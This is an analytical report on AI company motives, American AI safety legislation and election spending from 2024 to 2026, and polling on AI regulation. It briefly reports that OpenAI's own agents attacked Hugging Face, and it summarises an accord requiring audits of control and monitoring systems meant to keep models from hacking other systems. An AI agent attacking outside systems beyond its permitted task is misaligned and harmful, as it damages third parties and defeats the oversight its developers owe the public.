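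| xAI | Access to its Grok models | Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, then launched xAI | Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20%, but xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code | Musk backed pacing |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Nothing directly; it invests in start-ups | Andreessen compared preventing AI from saving lives to murder | It wanted government to regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development | It helped fund campaigns against supporters of strict state rules |

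Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz fit the theory best. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone in the race, so it profits whoever wins. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many startups that fear the cost of regulation. Neither has changed its position much.

OpenAI and Google also followed their interests in 2025, when a new administration invited requests and both asked for protection from state laws. But they became more willing to accept limits in 2026, as did Microsoft, even though OpenAI and Google had more money at stake than ever. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, yet Times of Oman lists him among those who endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. VandeHei and Allen quote Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying there is "no path forward without regulation".

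Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $7 billion in October 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026, and over the same period it asked governments for stricter rules. But it also dropped its own promise to pause. A company that cared only about profit might make both choices, because a rule that binds everyone puts it at less of a disadvantage than a promise that binds only itself, and so would a company that cared about safety but couldn't risk falling behind.

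Altman became more cheerful about AI and less keen on regulation as OpenAI came closer to making a lot of money, but the timing proves little about why he changed. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and named large changes in the labour market as the downside.

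Then he changed his position again, and the timing fits either of two explanations. By September 2026, his own company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which would give any honest person a reason to worry more. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI, and a company in second place may welcome a slower race.

### Manufactured doubt

Industries have deliberately misled the public about danger before. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few prominent physicists helped companies and political groups dispute the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." Tobacco companies only had to persuade people that scientists were still arguing, not prove that cigarettes were safe, because most people won't support a strict law while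 the experts seem divided.

Oreskes and Conway don't think money was the physicists' main motive. The physicists were committed anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. So a person can spread false doubt on an industry's behalf out of sincere political conviction.

Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied this history to AI in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), which asks whether companies might one day promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He judged that most scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate, but he expected large companies to come to have a strong profit motive to play down the danger. He thought such a campaign would probably succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain and companies could already quote many sceptics.

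The profit motive Baum expected now exists, but proving that anyone has acted on it dishonestly would take more evidence, such as the millions of pages of internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. In one from 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive, which the industry kept denying in public for decades. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived people about the dangers of smoking. For climate change, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared forecasts by Exxon's scientists with later temperatures in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). The scientists had predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and most of their forecasts were accurate, while the company's leaders publicly called climate models unreliable.

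Nothing comparable has come to light about AI. No known document shows Huang, Zuckerberg or Andreessen privately believing that extinction is likely while denying it in public. The available evidence is weaker and points in several directions:

- In 2023 TIME obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems weren't inherently "high risk" under the law. That is a gap between public and private positions, but the dispute was mainly about legal categories, not extinction.
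- According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop warning about AI, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were endangering the world. This shows an interest in managing opinion. But two years later Zuckerberg told an interviewer that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, so he probably believed what he was telling Musk.
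- A lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made public some of the founders' early emails. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly nobody could. In private, then, he was as worried as he was on his blog, which is evidence against the claim that the early warnings were an act.

The absence of incriminating documents is only weak evidence of honesty, because the tobacco companies' internal papers also stayed secret for decades. The FTC's demands for AI companies' safety records might bring similar documents to light. Records showing that executives denied a high risk their own researchers had estimated would be especially strong evidence of dishonesty. So far, the most striking opinions from inside the companies have supported the public warnings. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting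 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and Amodei has confirmed some of that reporting.

The comparison with tobacco has another weakness. By the 1960s researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted how many died of lung cancer. There is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI, and experts disagree about the risk, so sceptics don't have to manufacture doubt. But a company can still misuse honest doubt by treating it as a reason to do nothing, as tobacco companies did when they kept asking for more research.

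### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

Someone who profits from a belief may still hold it sincerely. In motivated reasoning, people come to believe what suits them, usually by examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement for real money. When the students knew which side they were on before they read the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Students who already had a side read the same evidence in that side's favour. The head of an AI company may have billions of dollars and a life's work at stake, while these students had only a few dollars and an hour.

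An industry can also become more optimistic without anybody changing their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineers, half are worried about AI and half are not. If 10% of the worried engineers and 30% of the others join AI companies, the companies will employ 50 worried engineers and 150 unworried ones, so 75% of these employees will be unworried. If a third of the worried employees later resign, as Coxon did, the figure rises to 82%. A poll of the remaining employees would overstate optimism among engineers as a whole, even though every one of them may have thought the question through honestly.

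Selection can also make people at AI companies more alarmed than the public. People who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it, so these companies attract people who expect it to become very powerful. Anthropic in particular recruits people who worry about safety, which may partly explain Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Huang's 0% may likewise reflect who chooses to run a chip company.

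Lying, motivated reasoning and selection need different remedies. Internal documents can expose liars, but they won't expose motivated reasoners, who write the same things in private memos as they say in speeches. Motivated reasoners are more likely to correct themselves if they have to state in advance what would change their minds, or answer people who have no stake in the result. To correct for selection in who works in the industry, you have to ask people outside it too.

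### Why motive can't settle the question

Suppose you think a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and then an expert warns you about it. The value of the warning depends on how often that expert would give it if the system were safe.

| Kind of expert | Warns if it is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Your estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 47% |
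| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A motive makes a warning less informative, but it isn't evidence against the danger. If an expert would have warned you whatever the facts were, the warning leaves the estimate at 10%, where it began. The same is true of reassurance. If Huang would call AI safe whatever the facts were, his saying so is no reason to think it either safe or dangerous.

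*The men building AI want us to fear it*, by the Indian journalists Samrat X and Sharma (2026), similarly suggests that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone, since both can be true. A burglar alarm salesman gains by telling you that your lock is broken, but you can check whether he is right by trying the door.

People can sometimes check an argument about AI without knowing what the person making it owns. Huang's reasoning about accuracy and Sacks's about fixed costs are two examples.

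A speaker's motive matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. Only a company's staff may know how an unreleased model behaves, and both Amodei's warnings and Zuckerberg's assurances depend partly on such knowledge. If an independent evaluator had full access to the models and was free to publish, their sincerity would matter much less.

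## How these arguments shape American law and elections

Independent evaluators can check what a company says about its models only if the company gives them access or a law requires it to. California's legislature passed such a law in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it a month later. Opponents of AI rules have used the arguments against precaution in nearly every American fight over those rules since then. They have won some and lost others, often for reasons that had little to do with AI.

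### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. The developer couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could sue.

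Investors, start-up groups and most of the big developers campaigned against the bill. Several of their best-known claims don't match the text the legislature passed.

| Claim | What the final bill said | How well the claim holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | It contained no such crime. An earlier draft made it perjury to lie to the state about safety, and legislators removed that too | Wrong about both versions |
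| It would crush start-ups | It exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and modified versions that cost less than $10 million | Wrong about nearly all start-ups, but the first draft could have covered cheaper models that performed as well as the big ones |
| It would end open models, since nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer | The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled | Wrong about shutdowns, but a developer might still have had to answer for what others did with its model |
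| AI companies would leave California | It applied to companies that did business in the state, wherever they had their offices | Mostly wrong, because moving wouldn't have helped |

Some critics were describing a draft that legislators had already changed, partly because of their complaints. Legislators should respond to criticism this way, and the changes improved the bill. But the claim about jail was false from the start, and it was probably the most frightening one for a founder who hadn't read the bill.

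Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was almost the opposite of the start-ups' complaint. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

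The first objection, that the bill left out small models, is reasonable, but it is a reason to add to the bill, and Newsom didn't ask the legislature to do that. He had clearly heard the opponents' arguments too. Less than two weeks before the veto, he voiced concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers, and in his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

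Eight California Democrats in Congress had also asked him to veto the bill. One was Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and later became a prominent critic of self-regulation by AI companies.

### The attempts to override the states

After the veto, the industry's allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. They argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

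The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. The House's approval is therefore weak evidence of how many members the argument had persuaded.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money, because a budget bill has to deal with spending. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban, as did 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared it would protect technology companies from state laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version, but she then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz voted with the majority.

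Supporters tried again in the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to override those laws.

In 2025 Congress considered taking power away from the states without setting any national safety rules. By September 2026 supporters of preemption were offering much more in return for it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would have overridden state AI laws, but would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold,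 2026) reports that the senators couldn't agree on how far the bill should go.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules has some merit. A small company that sells a hiring program in every state may need a lawyer to read each state's law. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that most state efforts concern uses of this kind, including chatbots and automated decisions. The complaint is weaker for frontier safety, where only a few states have acted and their laws are similar enough that a developer can reuse most of its paperwork.

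### The laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The table compares both laws with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
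| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before releasing a model | Test it, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
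| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 and RAISE mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing about safety, while SB 1047 would have made them meet a standard. A developer that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has probably obeyed SB 53. The public can at least read the plan. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which helps outsiders learn about models the company hasn't released.

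The fines are also much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. A $1 million fine is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Hochul's changes removed both.

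Illinois has gone further than either state. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026 and it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. That may be too late on Amodei's timetable, in which the dangerous period begins around March 2027.

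### The money

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate rejected the ban on state laws, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network began with about $100 million and favors light regulation and one national rulebook. Andreessen and his firm's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

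Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence. A person can want both limits and a single set of national rules, but a network that campaigns against supporters of strict state laws makes any binding limit harder to pass.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition limits how directly Anthropic can influence a race, but its gift could still free up other donors' money for elections.

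Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million through them. State legislative campaigns are much cheaper than campaigns for Congress, so that money could have more influence there. State legislatures have also passed all of the binding frontier safety laws so far.

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of official records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

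Leading the Future said it opposed Bores because laws like his would hold American AI back. But some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that sells to the immigration authorities. The campaign's funders apparently didn't expect arguments about regulation or China to win over Democratic voters in Manhattan.

Bores finished second. Leading the Future could call that a success, but his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The network may have hoped to show other politicians that writing an AI law brings millions of dollars of attacks, but if so, this didn't deter Lasher. Bores thinks the spending drew more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

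The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources attribute this low share to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may earn the winner's goodwill.

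Spending on safe seats also makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost on 3 November to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races also lost, so voters weren't simply choosing safety over speed. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success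 to anger about data centres.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a tracker that White runs. The $250 million figure in many reports includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But about two thirds of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, including the large sums it spent in Ohio, so the result is a poor measure of how AI money affects elections. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

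### An accord over lunch

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies for lunch at the White House. He and the companies then published a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

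The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out its four points:

- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's control and monitoring systems work as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.
- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
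- An internal team makes sure that all of these controls are working.

These are sensible precautions, and they go beyond what some of the companies had accepted before. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, which included a yearly outside audit. The accord has also had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it signed up outside assessors in November.

But the auditor's task is so narrow that if a company's weak controls work as designed, the auditor can honestly report that they are operating as intended. None of the four points sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. The accord also omits pacing, which Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed that month.

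No authority enforces it, either. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’* that the document has no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety.

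The FTC might be able to act against a company that claimed to follow the accord and didn't. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and left out the FTC.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) was the first to report that the idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg. It grew out of his conversation with Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, when they sat together at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win over the other guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

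Two weeks before the accord, Zuckerberg argued publicly that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). A contested argument against joint action thus became the official position of the government and six companies, including one whose chief executive, Amodei, had called for a joint slowdown. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that AI had very real risks and that ways to deal with them were still under discussion.

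*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a step towards self-regulation that is positive in many ways but leaves questions unanswered. Self-regulation has advantages because companies, unlike Congress, can agree on a standard in a week and change it when the technology changes.

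Khanna (2026) objects that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes or nuclear operators grade themselves. The aviation comparison is slightly oversimplified, because American regulators have long let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying its planes. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress tightened the government's supervision of those employees. So self-policing can be part of a safety system, but someone outside the company has to be able to overrule it.

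Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Outside the White House that afternoon, Johnson pushed back on calls for regulation, praised the industry's statement of principles and promised that Congress would keep deliberating.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards. According to Roll Call, frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

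Cruz objected, and under Senate rules a single objection blocks such a request. He said he shared the safety concerns and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. He argued that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and did nothing about the patchwork of state laws. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating hastily.

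Some of these arguments are convincing. Warner's bill didn't yet have a number, and few senators could have studied it properly. A board that can write binding technical standards has a lot of power, and companies should be able to challenge its decisions in court.

The point about China is weaker. Forty-five days is about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a developer would lose those days only once if it kept working on its next model. It would have been fairer for Cruz to ask for limits on standards that would slow research every year.

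Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves or maximise the value of those offerings. This financial motive is a good reason for outside enforcement, but it doesn't show that this board was the right enforcer.

The failed request is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the bill, because senators often ask for unanimous consent to draw attention to an issue when they expect someone to refuse. Republicans weren't united behind Cruz's position. In The Washington Post that day, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Warner promised to keep trying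 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already there. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the provisions that drew criticism: evaluators wouldn't need a licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws.

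The court requirement matters most because it determines who has to prove what. Under SB 1047, a developer had to take reasonable care before releasing a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to gather evidence about a model that the developer understood far better, then persuade a judge that catastrophe was close. Even someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk might struggle to show that a particular model made it "imminent". A judge may also need weeks to decide, and nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

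A court protects companies from officials who abuse their power. Anthropic had reason to want that protection, because it spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Cruz had also asked for independent judges two weeks before the leak, so the provision may have been meant to win Republican votes.

Whether to license evaluators is harder to decide. Without licences, a developer could hire a friendly evaluator, much as banks before 2008 paid the agencies that rated their bonds. But a slow or politicised licensing system could approve only a few evaluators, or keep out critical ones.

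Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The wording may have been a drafting mistake, as the company implied. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 and opposed the 2025 ban, so its allies were right to check whether it still held those positions. The draft was still far stricter than the accord Anthropic had signed in September, because the draft gave the government at least some power to stop a release.

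### What moved the lawmakers

Election spending can't explain the earliest decisions, because Leading the Future didn't exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when the House passed the ban on state laws. Ordinary lobbying may have influenced both, but it didn't save the ban in the Senate. The threat of election spending could also discourage politicians from proposing AI laws, and election results wouldn't show that effect. The losses in November probably made that threat less frightening.

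Newsom's two decisions are the best evidence that drafting mattered. He considered two bills by the same senator a year apart, with the same industry in his state and the same worries about China. He vetoed SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, and signed SB 53, which mainly required disclosure. It also helped that after the veto he asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and that SB 53 drew on their report. However, companies have less reason to fight a bill that requires less of them, so the weaker opposition may have mattered as much as the better drafting.

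The race argument did best when its supporters needed the fewest votes. Cruz used it to argue for the ban on state laws in 2025, when he needed a majority of the Senate, and lost 99 to 1. He used it again in September 2026, when one objection was enough, and won. The accord didn't need a vote. American lawmaking makes it much easier to stop a bill than to pass one, so an argument for doing nothing can succeed without persuading many people.

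Party politics explains less than one might expect. Democrats in Congress helped defeat a California bill from a member of their own party, and Republican governors helped defeat a ban backed by Republicans. In Washington, Trump's personal opposition has probably mattered more than his party's views. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as an obstacle to agreement, and Republican senators had little to gain from fighting him weeks before an election.

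The accord didn't cause the deadlock. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterms had nearly gone. Hours before the lunch began, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. But Johnson could cite the accord when reporters asked him about legislation. Without it, he would have had to defend doing nothing two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

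Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so Republicans who want to override state laws will need Democratic votes. Democrats who want a safety board will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Senators failed in September to agree on a trade of national safety rules for preemption, but because each party will need the other, that trade is likely to come up again. The strength of the national rules would then matter more than it did in 2025, because California, New York and Illinois now have their own laws that preemption could override.

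## What the arguments do to public opinion

The politicians who negotiate that trade will answer to voters who mostly want AI to slow down. Most Americans held that view before the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and still held it after Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Arguments against precaution may still have an effect, since support for rules might be even higher without them. Polls measure public opinion, but to learn what changes it, researchers have to show different arguments to people chosen at random.

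### Where people stand

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center ran from 24 to 28 September. 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was right. 76% of Democrats said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans, ten days after a Republican president's hoax posts.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 people polled said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

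September's warnings probably don't explain these results. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* in February, months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Even then, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls aren't quite comparable, because Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. Without those people, Pew's figure would be 75%. Opinion may have shifted between February and September, but there was no obvious jump.

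Pew has also asked since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports 52% in June 2026, among 3,488 adults. Most of the public argument about pauses, cures and China took place after 2023, and it has hardly changed this number. Other measures have moved more. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

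People worry about jobs at least as much as about losing control. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development, not stop it. In a panel run for the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), however, just under half (48.6%) of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

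More people support regulating AI than fear it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action was extremely or very urgent.

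A pause is a much stronger measure, and the evidence for its popularity comes largely from people who want one. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, reported in its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. The figure may still be right, but "until safety is proven" is an appealing phrase, and a question that mentioned delays to new medicines might get a different answer.

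People outside the United States also want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that measured agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial.

### What changes when a question mentions China

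Americans seem to want very different things depending on whether a poll question includes a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked only how important it was for America to lead. Three other polls made people choose. Gallup did so in 2025 with a question about slower development. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that set caution against competition. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports the hardest choice, which Change Research put to 2,702 registered voters.

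| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it for America to lead the world in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew, June 2026 | How important is it for America to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very important |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% said yes |
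| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% chose careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race America has to win. Its survey shows that people want to win, but it didn't ask what they would give up to do so. Change Research found in 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's progress. When voters had to choose between that lead and stricter rules, most chose the rules. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it.

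The Fox News question slightly overstates support for caution, since few people will tell a pollster that they oppose being careful. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign. The campaign's members include musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, and sponsors can influence the choice of question. But TIME reported the same pattern in 2024, when large majorities were sceptical of racing China without rules at home.

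Mentioning China seems to sway some people. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that a plurality of Americans considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to their safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that this threat can soften support for restrictions, although supporters of rapid development were still a minority.

Part of the race argument may also fail because few people believe America is ahead. Trump warned that a slowdown would squander America's lead, but in Pew's June survey only 12% of adults thought America was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. People who think America is behind may want to hurry even more, or may decide there is no lead to protect.

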